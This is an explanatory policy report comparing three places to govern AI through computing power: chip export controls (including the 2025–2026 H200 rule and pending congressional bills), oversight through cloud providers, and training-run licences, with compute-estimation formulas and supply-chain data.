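# Governing AI through computing power: chip supply chains, cloud providers and training-run licences compared

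## Computing power and the three places to govern it

Computing power, or compute, is the processing that trains or runs an artificial intelligence (AI) system, together with the hardware that supplies it. It is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data, from which a system learns, and algorithms, the procedures that turn data into a working model. Governments have started to regulate AI through compute. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union (EU) places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

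A government can intervene at three points: when companies make and sell chips, when cloud providers rent out computing capacity, and when a developer starts a large training run, the weeks or months of computation that set a model's parameters. The case for intervening at each point depends on how developers build the largest models and where they get the hardware.

### Why training takes tens of thousands of chips

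A language model is a network of numbers called parameters. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one. Software compares the prediction with the real text, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. The cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, so engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on real numbers.

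Developers accept the expense because the return is fairly predictable. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow. These laws are less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Computation per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, and developers covered most of the gap by spending more and buying more chips.

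The H100 is a data-centre processor that the American company Nvidia designed for AI work. A single H100 would need roughly 8,000 years to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), so developers spread the work over tens of thousands of AI chips computing in parallel. The chips have to combine their results throughout the run, which requires very fast links between them, so developers usually keep them close together.

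### From chip design to training run

The supply chain for such a cluster starts with a chip designer, usually Nvidia. The designer sends its plans to a fabrication plant. The Taiwanese firm TSMC owns the plants that make the large majority of advanced AI chips. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot add supply quickly. Other firms assemble and test the chips.

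Finished chips go into servers, which go into data centres. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would draw about 128 megawatts. Facilities on this scale can cost billions of dollars, and the builder needs permits and an allocation of electricity.

A few companies, including Google and Meta, are large enough to own the chips they train on. Most developers rent chips from a compute provider, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China. After the training run, the developer needs chips again for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but there are so many answers that inference accounts for most AI compute. Amazon's cloud business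 once said inference made up 90% of its workload. A building full of AI chips is therefore not in itself evidence that anyone is training a new model.

### An object, a service and an act

A rule on chips regulates a physical object and binds the designers, manufacturers and exporters who supply it. It applies before anyone knows what the buyer will compute. The same rule covers a chip meant for weather forecasting and one meant for a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Once a chip is sold, the seller has little control over it, and it keeps working for years wherever it ends up.

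Cloud providers keep their chips and sell time on them, which gives them a continuing relationship with the user. They meter use, bill for it and can cut off access. Proposals to govern AI through cloud providers borrow the know-your-customer check from banking, which would require providers to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it is doing. These checks would not cover a developer that owns its data centres, because no independent provider stands between that developer and its chips.

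A rule on training runs binds the developer, whoever owns the hardware. A mild rule requires the developer only to notify the authority, while a strong one requires it to obtain a licence before the run begins. Of the three places to govern computing power, the training run is closest to what worries governments, the creation of a powerful model. It is also where an authority depends most on the developer's own account.

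All three apply before the public uses the finished model, whereas regulators in most industries restrict harmful uses or hold manufacturers liable for faulty products. Sastry and colleagues expect rules of that kind for AI too, but they argue that such rules would fail against the most severe risks. Training a model takes an enormous cluster, but one copy can run on perhaps a few dozen chips. If a developer publishes the parameters, or a thief copies them, an authority has little hope of finding every machine that runs the model. Some harms also spread far beyond the place of use, as when a model helps to design a pathogen and somebody circulates the design. The argument is strongest for models that are dangerous simply because they exist. It gives no reason to look at compute for harms that depend on context, such as bias in a hiring tool.

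### Four properties, and how compute rates on them

Why choose compute over data or algorithms? Sastry and colleagues answer with four properties:

- Detectability is how easily an outsider can discover that a resource exists or is in use. Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that consume a great deal of power.
- Excludability is how far an authority or owner can keep a particular actor from using the resource. Chips are physical, and whoever holds one can disconnect everybody else.
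- Quantifiability is how well people can measure, report and check the resource. Chips have serial production, published speeds and known memory sizes.
- Concentration, which they call supply chain concentration, is how few firms or sites supply a given step.

They then rate compute against the other inputs, and against the trained model that comes out at the end.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
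|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Computing power is easier to govern than algorithms, largely because it cannot be copied. Two people cannot use the same processing capacity at the same moment, but anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and its author cannot recall it. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to govern because citation counts and similar measures are poor guides to a researcher's ability, and because civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control people's work.

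These ratings are the authors' judgements, argued in prose without a repeatable scoring procedure, and individual cells are open to dispute. For instance, a trained model rates "low" on quantifiability. Its capabilities are hard to measure, but its parameters are as countable as chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the paper's nineteen authors, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note that several of the nineteen worked at OpenAI, a leading developer, and say it is healthy to suspect bias for that reason. They add that authorship does not imply agreement with every statement in the paper.

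Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects more pointedly that policy proposals still rely on compute being detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that they assume the necessary controls are technically feasible without showing that they are.

Another problem with a single rating for "compute" is that the four properties do not hold equally at the three points of control. They fit the chip best and the training run less well, most clearly in the case of detectability. An analyst with satellite images can probably find a large data centre, though an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial site. The analyst cannot tell from the images whether the machines inside are AI chips, since most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, much less whether the chips are training a model or serving one. To learn that, an authority needs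 information from the operator or the developer.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three ways a government might use control over compute. The first is to gain visibility into who is developing and using advanced AI, and on what scale. Compute providers and developers could report large training runs, or manufacturers and resellers could record each transfer of AI chips in an international registry. However, a regulator's file on every frontier project would be an attractive target for spies.

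Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government can subsidise chips for academics or for defensive research, or deny them to a rival, as the United States does through export controls.

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) uses "enforcement" to mean responding when someone breaks a rule. For example, a provider could cut off a developer that had skipped mandatory safety tests. More speculative versions would build the rule into the hardware. Chips could be designed to form fast connections with only a limited number of others, so that a buyer could not assemble them into a frontier-scale cluster. The paper acknowledges that no such chips existed when it was written.

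The three uses overlap, since withholding compute from an offender is both allocation and enforcement, but each point of control lends itself to a particular use. Export controls on chips mainly allocate compute. Cloud providers are well placed to supply visibility and can also enforce rules. Training-run licences are a tool for enforcement, but they depend on visibility, because an authority cannot punish an unlicensed run it never learns about.

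### Measuring hardware and measuring runs

Rules on compute use two quantities that are easy to confuse because their names are similar. Hardware capacity is a rate, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), while the size of a training run is the total number of operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it works at that speed for a week.

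US export controls measure the chip. Their yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels the gain in speed. For the H100, NVIDIA (2024) lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second with "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros in a calculation, and states that speeds are half as high without it. The 16-bit speed without sparsity is therefore about 989 trillion, which multiplied by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit speed is twice as high, so multiplying it by 8 gives the same TPP.

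For the size of a run, the European Commission (2025) offers developers two methods in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the utilisation, which is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is well below 100%, partly because chips wait for data from one another.

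The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, take place when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software traces the error back and computes the adjustment. The approximation suits large dense language models, in which every parameter is active for every token. The Commission applies it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and arrives at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens.

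The hardware formula can also be used to calculate how many chips a training run of a given size needs, and for how long. An H100 with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 40% performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 chips would finish in about 29 days. One with 10,000 chips would take about 290 days but draw only about a tenth of the power. A rule that applies only above a certain cluster size could miss the slower run, while a rule on total FLOP would cover both, provided that somebody reports the total.

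Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. That holds well for chips, but Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standard method for measuring the compute used in a training run, and there is disagreement about what to include. The Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even samples the developer throws away, but not safety evaluations or failed experiments. The Commission accepts an error of 30%. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on bulk data. They would leave out later refinement, which usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest typical case. Those figures date from 2024 and will not hold for a developer that devotes a large share of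 its chips to reinforcement learning after pre-training. They also estimate that refinement can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a total that leaves out refinement may miss a large gain in capability even when it omits little compute.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, whereas TPP weights them by bit length. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can get up to twice as many FLOP from the same chips in the same time, though the chips' TPP stays the same.

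The hardware formula also shows who holds which information. A chip's seller knows its peak speed and how many it has sold. A provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills by the chip-hour. Only the developer can be counted on to know the utilisation, the parameters and the tokens. An authority can use the provider's records to calculate an upper limit on the size of a run and check whether a developer's figure is plausible, but it cannot confirm the exact figure.

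### Four positions and two disagreements

There are four main positions on where to intervene, if anywhere. Supporters of chip controls want to act where the supply chain is narrowest, because a handful of firms there make something their customers cannot make themselves. Supporters of oversight through compute providers argue that a firm that meters its customers' use can tell them apart and, unlike a chip exporter, can withdraw access after the sale. Advocates of licensing want developers to get permission before the largest training runs, because they believe an authority can do little about a dangerous model once copies exist. Opponents of all three consider compute a poor proxy for risk and would prefer governments to regulate what models can do or how people use them.

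The four positions differ on two questions of fact, one of which is how fast the controls weaken. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets per unit of compute, keeps rising, so a fixed limit on chips or FLOP restricts capability less each year. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models at any given time will still come from a few actors with very large clusters, as long as additional compute keeps producing gains. That is reassuring if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but much less so if it comes from a fixed level of capability that cheaper models will reach later.

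The other question is whether an authority can find large amounts of computing power and withhold them from a determined actor. Smuggled chips, concealed data centres and training spread across many smaller sites would undermine the "high" ratings for detectability and excludability. All three points of control depend to some degree on those ratings being right.

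## The case for controlling chips where they are made and sold

Supporters of chip controls argue that because so few companies can make AI chips, a government can regulate those companies without having to find or supervise their thousands of customers. The controls also affect actors outside the government's jurisdiction. For example, the US Congress can forbid Nvidia to sell chips to a Chinese laboratory, even though it cannot order that laboratory to report its training runs.

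In Washington, supporters of chip controls mostly talk about a race with China. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing in January 2026 that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely. In April, after a classified briefing, he and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened the American advantage. Their statement, the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), contains no figures, and outsiders cannot check the evidence behind it. By this standard, a control succeeds if it keeps a rival behind, even if the rival later builds a dangerous model.

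### Who makes the machines, the memory and the chips

Four steps in the supply chain have especially few suppliers. The shares below are rounded estimates for 2025, except for lithography, where ASML has no competitor.

| Step | Largest supplier | Approximate share | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | None |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | 90% | Samsung, Intel |
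| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, South Korea | More than half | Samsung, Micron |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, United States | 80–90% of sales | AMD, and cloud firms' own chips |

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Two companies, ASML and Nikon of Japan, supply advanced DUV machines. These machines matter more to the current dispute because Chinese factories already own many of them.

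High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor. An AI chip has to fetch parameters from memory constantly, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, which gives a government a second way to restrict AI chips even if the buyer can make the processor.

Design is the least secure of the four. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, but Google trains its Gemini models on processors it designs itself, and Amazon and Microsoft also have their own. A rule aimed only at Nvidia would miss those chips, but a performance limit covers chips from any designer. All of these chips still depend on a few fabrication plants and memory makers.

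Most of the steps in the chip supply chain that depend on a few companies are outside the United States, so the US government needs either the cooperation of Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese authorities or a legal way to bind companies in those places without it.

### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes a list of controlled items. For AI chips, the main test is total processing performance (TPP). An exporter whose chip exceeds the limit needs a licence to send it to certain countries, or to companies headquartered there.

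BIS and other government departments then review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse it unless the applicant shows a good reason for an exception. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh the buyer, the intended use and the safeguards without that presumption. A change in the review standard can alter how many chips are approved even if the written limit on the chip stays the same.

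If TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan and a distributor in Singapore sells it to a Chinese firm, the United States still claims authority over the chip, even though it never enters the country. The claim rests on the foreign direct product rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that this rule extends American controls to certain foreign-made goods that incorporate US technology. The rule can also cover goods made with American equipment or software, and practically every advanced plant uses some of both. Foreign manufacturers comply because they would otherwise risk losing the tools, software and customers they need.

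### From the 2022 controls to the H200 rule

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992, was just above the processing threshold. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but slower links.

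BIS dropped the link test in October 2023, which brought the A800 under control. It also added a test of performance density (TPP divided by chip area) so that companies could not avoid the controls by selling many small chips in place of one large one. Because each rule set precise thresholds, Nvidia could design chips to stay within them. It responded to the new rule with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but memory fast enough to make it useful for inference.

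The December 2024 rules added high-bandwidth memory, more manufacturing equipment and about 140 companies. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a framework that would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May, before the main requirements took effect, that it would rescind the framework. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States had updated its controls every year until December 2024, but had made no substantive update to the chip and equipment controls since. The Trump administration did require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, but relented in July.

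It then went further. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which combines the H100's processing speed with more and faster memory. The rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since 15 January, moves chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800, fits comfortably. So does AMD's MI325X, though with little room to spare on TPP. To qualify, an exporter to China or Macau has to certify, among other things, that:

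- American customers will not wait longer for chips, and production for China will not divert factory capacity from them.
- The total TPP of the product sold to China and Macau since its launch will not exceed half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment, on US territory, before export.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and the buyer has procedures to stop prohibited parties from using them remotely.
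- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights (a model's trained parameters) to undisclosed users without permission.

The exporter must also name any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. These conditions draw heavily on proposals for cloud oversight, but BIS has to rely on certifications from the exporter, who gets much of the information from the buyer. The rule lets BIS check by any method it considers appropriate, but it is less clear how BIS would check who is using a server in China. BIS expects about 100 extra applications a year and 28.3 hours of extra paperwork in total, or around 17 minutes per application, which is implausibly short for the certifications and supporting data it requires.

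A day before the rule took effect, Trump signed a 25% tariff on imported AI chips that are not for American use. Mondaq (2026) lists two performance brackets, a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100, each paired with a narrow range of memory bandwidth. In practice, these fit the H200 and the MI325X. Chips for US data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt. Chips fabricated in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, which allows the government to collect the 25% tariff.

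### What has reached China

Companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to licensing records that Mast's committee released in November. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, described these chips, roughly 30% of the total, as "sent to China", but the records cover approvals, and far fewer were delivered.

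None of the approved chips had shipped by May (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000.

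By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* explains that China's National Development and Reform Commission has to approve each purchase, and that regulators wanted companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. But the American rule keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries. That left little besides Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. Nvidia reportedly had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mostly for Chinese buyers. Running them would take roughly 625 megawatts before cooling, more than the 581 or so megawatts that all of Hong Kong's data centres have together.

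Nvidia's sales to China picked up, reaching $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that would be about 96,000 chips, or 11% of the number approved. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason. The number of chips approved is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power a country has gained.

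### How the chip rates before and after its sale

Concentration, excludability, quantifiability and detectability favour controlling chips where they are made and sold, up to delivery. After that, most of the ratings for these four properties fall.

| Property | Before delivery | After delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | High: a few manufacturers and designers | Low: many owners, resellers and tenants |
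| Excludability | High: the seller can refuse to ship | Low: the seller usually cannot take the chip back or turn it off |
| Quantifiability | High: known specifications and production numbers | Medium: the numbers remain known, but not who uses the chips |
| Detectability | High: production takes place in a few large plants | Medium: a data centre is conspicuous, a crate of chips is not |

The rating for quantifiability before delivery is the most solid of these. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed and memory bandwidth without relying on the buyer's honesty. But these measurements are only a proxy for usefulness. The A800 and H20 both complied with the limits in force at the time and were still valuable to Chinese developers.

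Controls on making and selling chips rate poorly after delivery, so policymakers keep adding other controls to them. Smugglers can resell chips, so the proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to track the chips. Chinese developers can also rent restricted chips in other countries, a gap that the Commerce Department began to close with a remote-access rule in November 2026.

### New chips and the installed base

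An export control restricts the flow of new chips but does not remove the installed base, the chips a country already has. Its effect therefore starts at zero and grows with each delivery the buyer misses.

A simple formula shows how quickly. Let K be the number of chips already installed, F the number a country would add each year without the control, and f the number it still adds each year with the control in place. After t years, the control has reduced the country's computing capacity by this share:

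reduction = (F − f) × t / (K + F × t)

If a country has a million chips and a control cuts the number it adds each year from 500,000 to 100,000, it will have 27% less capacity after one year than it would have had, and 48% less after three. The remaining 100,000 come from licences, smuggling and domestic factories combined. However long the control lasts, the reduction cannot exceed 80%, because a fifth of the supply continues. This calculation assumes that all chips are equally powerful and that none wear out. If old chips fail, or if the banned ones are much faster than those already installed, the control has a larger effect sooner.

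Export controls are unsuitable for an emergency because they don't affect chips that have already been delivered. If a government learns that a foreign laboratory is training a dangerous model, stopping further deliveries will not interrupt the run. Relaxing the controls is also hard to reverse. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, but the chips it delivered before October will keep working for years.

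A seller cannot see what its chips compute, and a buyer that answers every question truthfully today may change its plans next year. A more detailed licence application cannot solve this, because the information that matters does not exist until somebody runs the software.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese production

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Customers who cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), domestic chips had already cornered the market by the time the H200 arrived.

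The H200 episode complicates this argument. The United States loosened its control, but China still used its own approvals to protect domestic chipmakers. If Chinese policy is to replace American chips whenever possible, selling China more of them will not end that effort. Critics can fairly answer that four years of American restrictions persuaded China that it needed this policy. But China was subsidising its semiconductor industry well before October 2022, so the controls may have accelerated the programme without causing it.

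Chinese chip output has been small relative to demand. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The first figure is an estimate from an official who administers the controls, and the second is a target. Even so, the 879,000 American chips that Washington approved in under six months exceed Huawei's reported target for all of 2026 by nearly half.

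The weaker performance of Chinese chips also limits how far they can replace Nvidia's. Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference, but most still rely on Nvidia for training. DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, tried to train a model on Huawei chips and failed, according to Tom's Hardware. Goel says Beijing decided to admit some H200s so that developers could continue training cutting-edge models. That decision is probably the best evidence that chip controls have had some effect, because Beijing would prefer not to need the chips. It does not prove that the controls hold back finished models by much, since how far Chinese models lag depends on efficiency as well as hardware.

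Supporters' second answer is to restrict chipmaking machines. Huawei depends largely on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to fabricate its processors. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC's advanced "7-nanometre" lines use imported deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines from ASML and Nikon, and that China has no domestic equivalent for volume production. The Chinese firm SMEE has built a candidate, but nobody has confirmed that a factory uses it in production. Without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, SMIC has to expose some layers of a chip several times, which takes longer and risks more defects.

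Memory is another constraint. CXMT, the main Chinese producer, aims by 2030 to hold 30% of the world market for dynamic random-access memory, the standard working memory of computers. High-bandwidth memory uses the same kind of chip, but the maker must also stack and connect several layers without damaging any of them. A larger share of the ordinary market would give CXMT money and experience, but would not by itself supply Huawei with the high-bandwidth memory for a million AI chips.

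Equipment controls also restrict only new sales and do not remove machines already in Chinese factories. But unlike an AI chip, a lithography machine needs spare parts and regular servicing by its manufacturer's engineers, so a supplier keeps some influence over a machine it sold years ago. ChinaTalk notes that the United States already forbids the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials to service advanced Chinese plants, while the Netherlands and Japan still allow ASML and Tokyo Electron to do so.

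The substitution objection is therefore stronger against controls on chips than against controls on equipment. A government worried mainly about Huawei's growth could sell China some chips, which would take customers away from Huawei, while refusing to sell it chipmaking equipment. The H200 rule allows some chip sales, as that strategy would, but many of its opponents in Congress want to block sales of both chips and equipment. The disagreement is over whether another 100,000 H200s would help Chinese developers more than blocking those sales would help Huawei. Nobody has published figures that settle it.

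### Lost sales and friction with allies

The immediate cost to Nvidia looks bearable. The $2.4 billion it earned from licensed sales to China was about 2% of its data-centre revenue in that quarter, which had more than doubled in a year. When factories cannot meet demand, a chip that does not go to China can go to another buyer. The long-run cost could be larger. Chinese programmers who write software for Huawei's chips may never return to Nvidia's, and Huawei could eventually sell those chips and software together in other countries.

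Equipment makers are more exposed. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a digest of foreign press reports, cites a JPMorgan estimate that the controls now before Congress would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objects that allies should agree on export controls through consultation, and the Dutch government calls the American bill unacceptable overreach. Japan also has to consider its own equipment makers, Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon.

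This friction results directly from the concentration that makes the control attractive. Because only ASML can supply the most advanced machines, a restriction works if the Netherlands cooperates, and the cost falls on one Dutch company. Washington can use the foreign direct product rule to impose its policy without Dutch cooperation. Frequent use would give foreign manufacturers a reason to design American parts out of their machines, which would eventually weaken the rule. China also objects. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported its protest in July, when the Senate's defence bill took up the new controls.

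### The MATCH and AI Overwatch Acts in December 2026

Both bills would write into law what the Commerce Department now decides. Lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, it would ban exports of advanced DUV machines to all of China and put five Chinese companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, under a presumption of denial for equipment, parts and servicing. American officials would have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with allies, after which Washington would impose its own on foreign firms.

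Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς* cites analysts at the brokerage Bernstein, who thought the original MATCH bill could freeze China's advanced chipmaking capacity at its current level. Congress has since weakened the bill. An amendment removed a blanket ban on one type of etching tool, and the latest version requires companies to get US permission to service restricted machines, instead of prohibiting it. Bernstein assumed that maintenance would become nearly impossible, so its forecast probably overstates the current bill's effect.

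The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 in January, despite opposition from within the White House, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Senator Jim Banks secured its inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, says the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe the updated ban as permanent.

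On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the two bills and the Chip Security Act to the final defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Neither chamber had yet passed the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House succeeded in removing a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. This time, the bills stayed in the package past the stage when an administration usually lobbies for its last changes.

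## The case for oversight through cloud providers

For several years, a Chinese developer that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. Chip controls did little to prevent this, because the chips never went to China and the developer never owned them. The data centre's operator was better placed to act, because it knew its customer, billed it and could close its account.

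Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments should use cloud providers to oversee AI developers. Authorities currently rely on what developers report about themselves, and developers have growing reasons to obscure that information. Compute providers are a second source. Governments already use private companies in this way, requiring banks to look out for illicit money and airlines to check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding. Far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can run a bank, and a provider can identify the few customers that matter by how much computing power they use.

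### Security, records, verification and enforcement

The proposal gives compute providers four roles, of which security is the least controversial. Providers already guard their buildings, control access to the machines and run firewalls, while customers protect their software and train their staff. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could require strong security by law from providers that host frontier models, as they already do from data centres that handle American health records or defence data. They rate current protection as probably sufficient against opportunistic attackers, if customers do their part, but insufficient against patient, well-funded experts, who are the most likely to target a frontier model.

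Record keeping requires little new work, because providers already have billing records. Under the proposal, a provider would keep those records and link each large account to a real legal entity. Governments could use anonymous totals to track national demand for computing power, and investigators could trace a harmful model back to whoever trained it. In many cases the records would stay with the provider until an authority produced a warrant or some other legal basis. Regulators might require automatic reports in some cases, such as a very large training run.

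A provider verifies what a customer says by comparing it with how the customer uses the chips. Suppose the law requires notice of any training run above a certain size, and a customer with 20,000 chips says it is training several models that all fall below the limit. If all 20,000 chips work as one group for two months, the statement is probably false. The provider can ask for an explanation, much as a bank asks about a strange transfer, and refer the case to the regulator if the answer is poor. Heim and colleagues think spot checks may be enough for less risky activities, with continuous monitoring for riskier ones. They also want providers to report in a standard form so that regulators can combine the reports. Otherwise, a developer could divide its work among several providers without giving any of them cause for suspicion.

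Providers enforce rules by restricting a customer's access. A provider could refuse to supply a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. If suspicion arises later, the provider could slow the work, take away some of the chips or close the account. The paper separates enforcement from verification because a provider might have to cut off a customer because of police intelligence that is not in its own records, or might discover a violation and leave the penalty to the regulator.

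### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Most of the proposal relies on information that providers already collect. The table lists what Heim and colleagues thought a provider could determine in 2024 without looking at a customer's code or data.

| Question | Can the provider answer it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Probably, with rigorous checks | Company documents, payment records |
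| How many chips did it use, and for how long? | Yes | Billing and allocation records |
| How much computation did a large workload take? | Yes, approximately | Chip count, duration, hardware monitoring |
| Was a large workload training or inference? | Probably | Patterns of use and of traffic between chips |
| What data did the model learn from? | No | Only the customer's data would show this |
| Did the developer run a particular safety test? | No | Only the customer's code would show this |

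Cloud providers can tell large training runs from inference by measuring chip use and network traffic, without inspecting the workload itself. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and the chips exchange results at regular intervals, so the traffic between them is heavy and steady. Inference usually runs on many small groups of chips with little traffic between groups, and the load rises and falls with the number of users.

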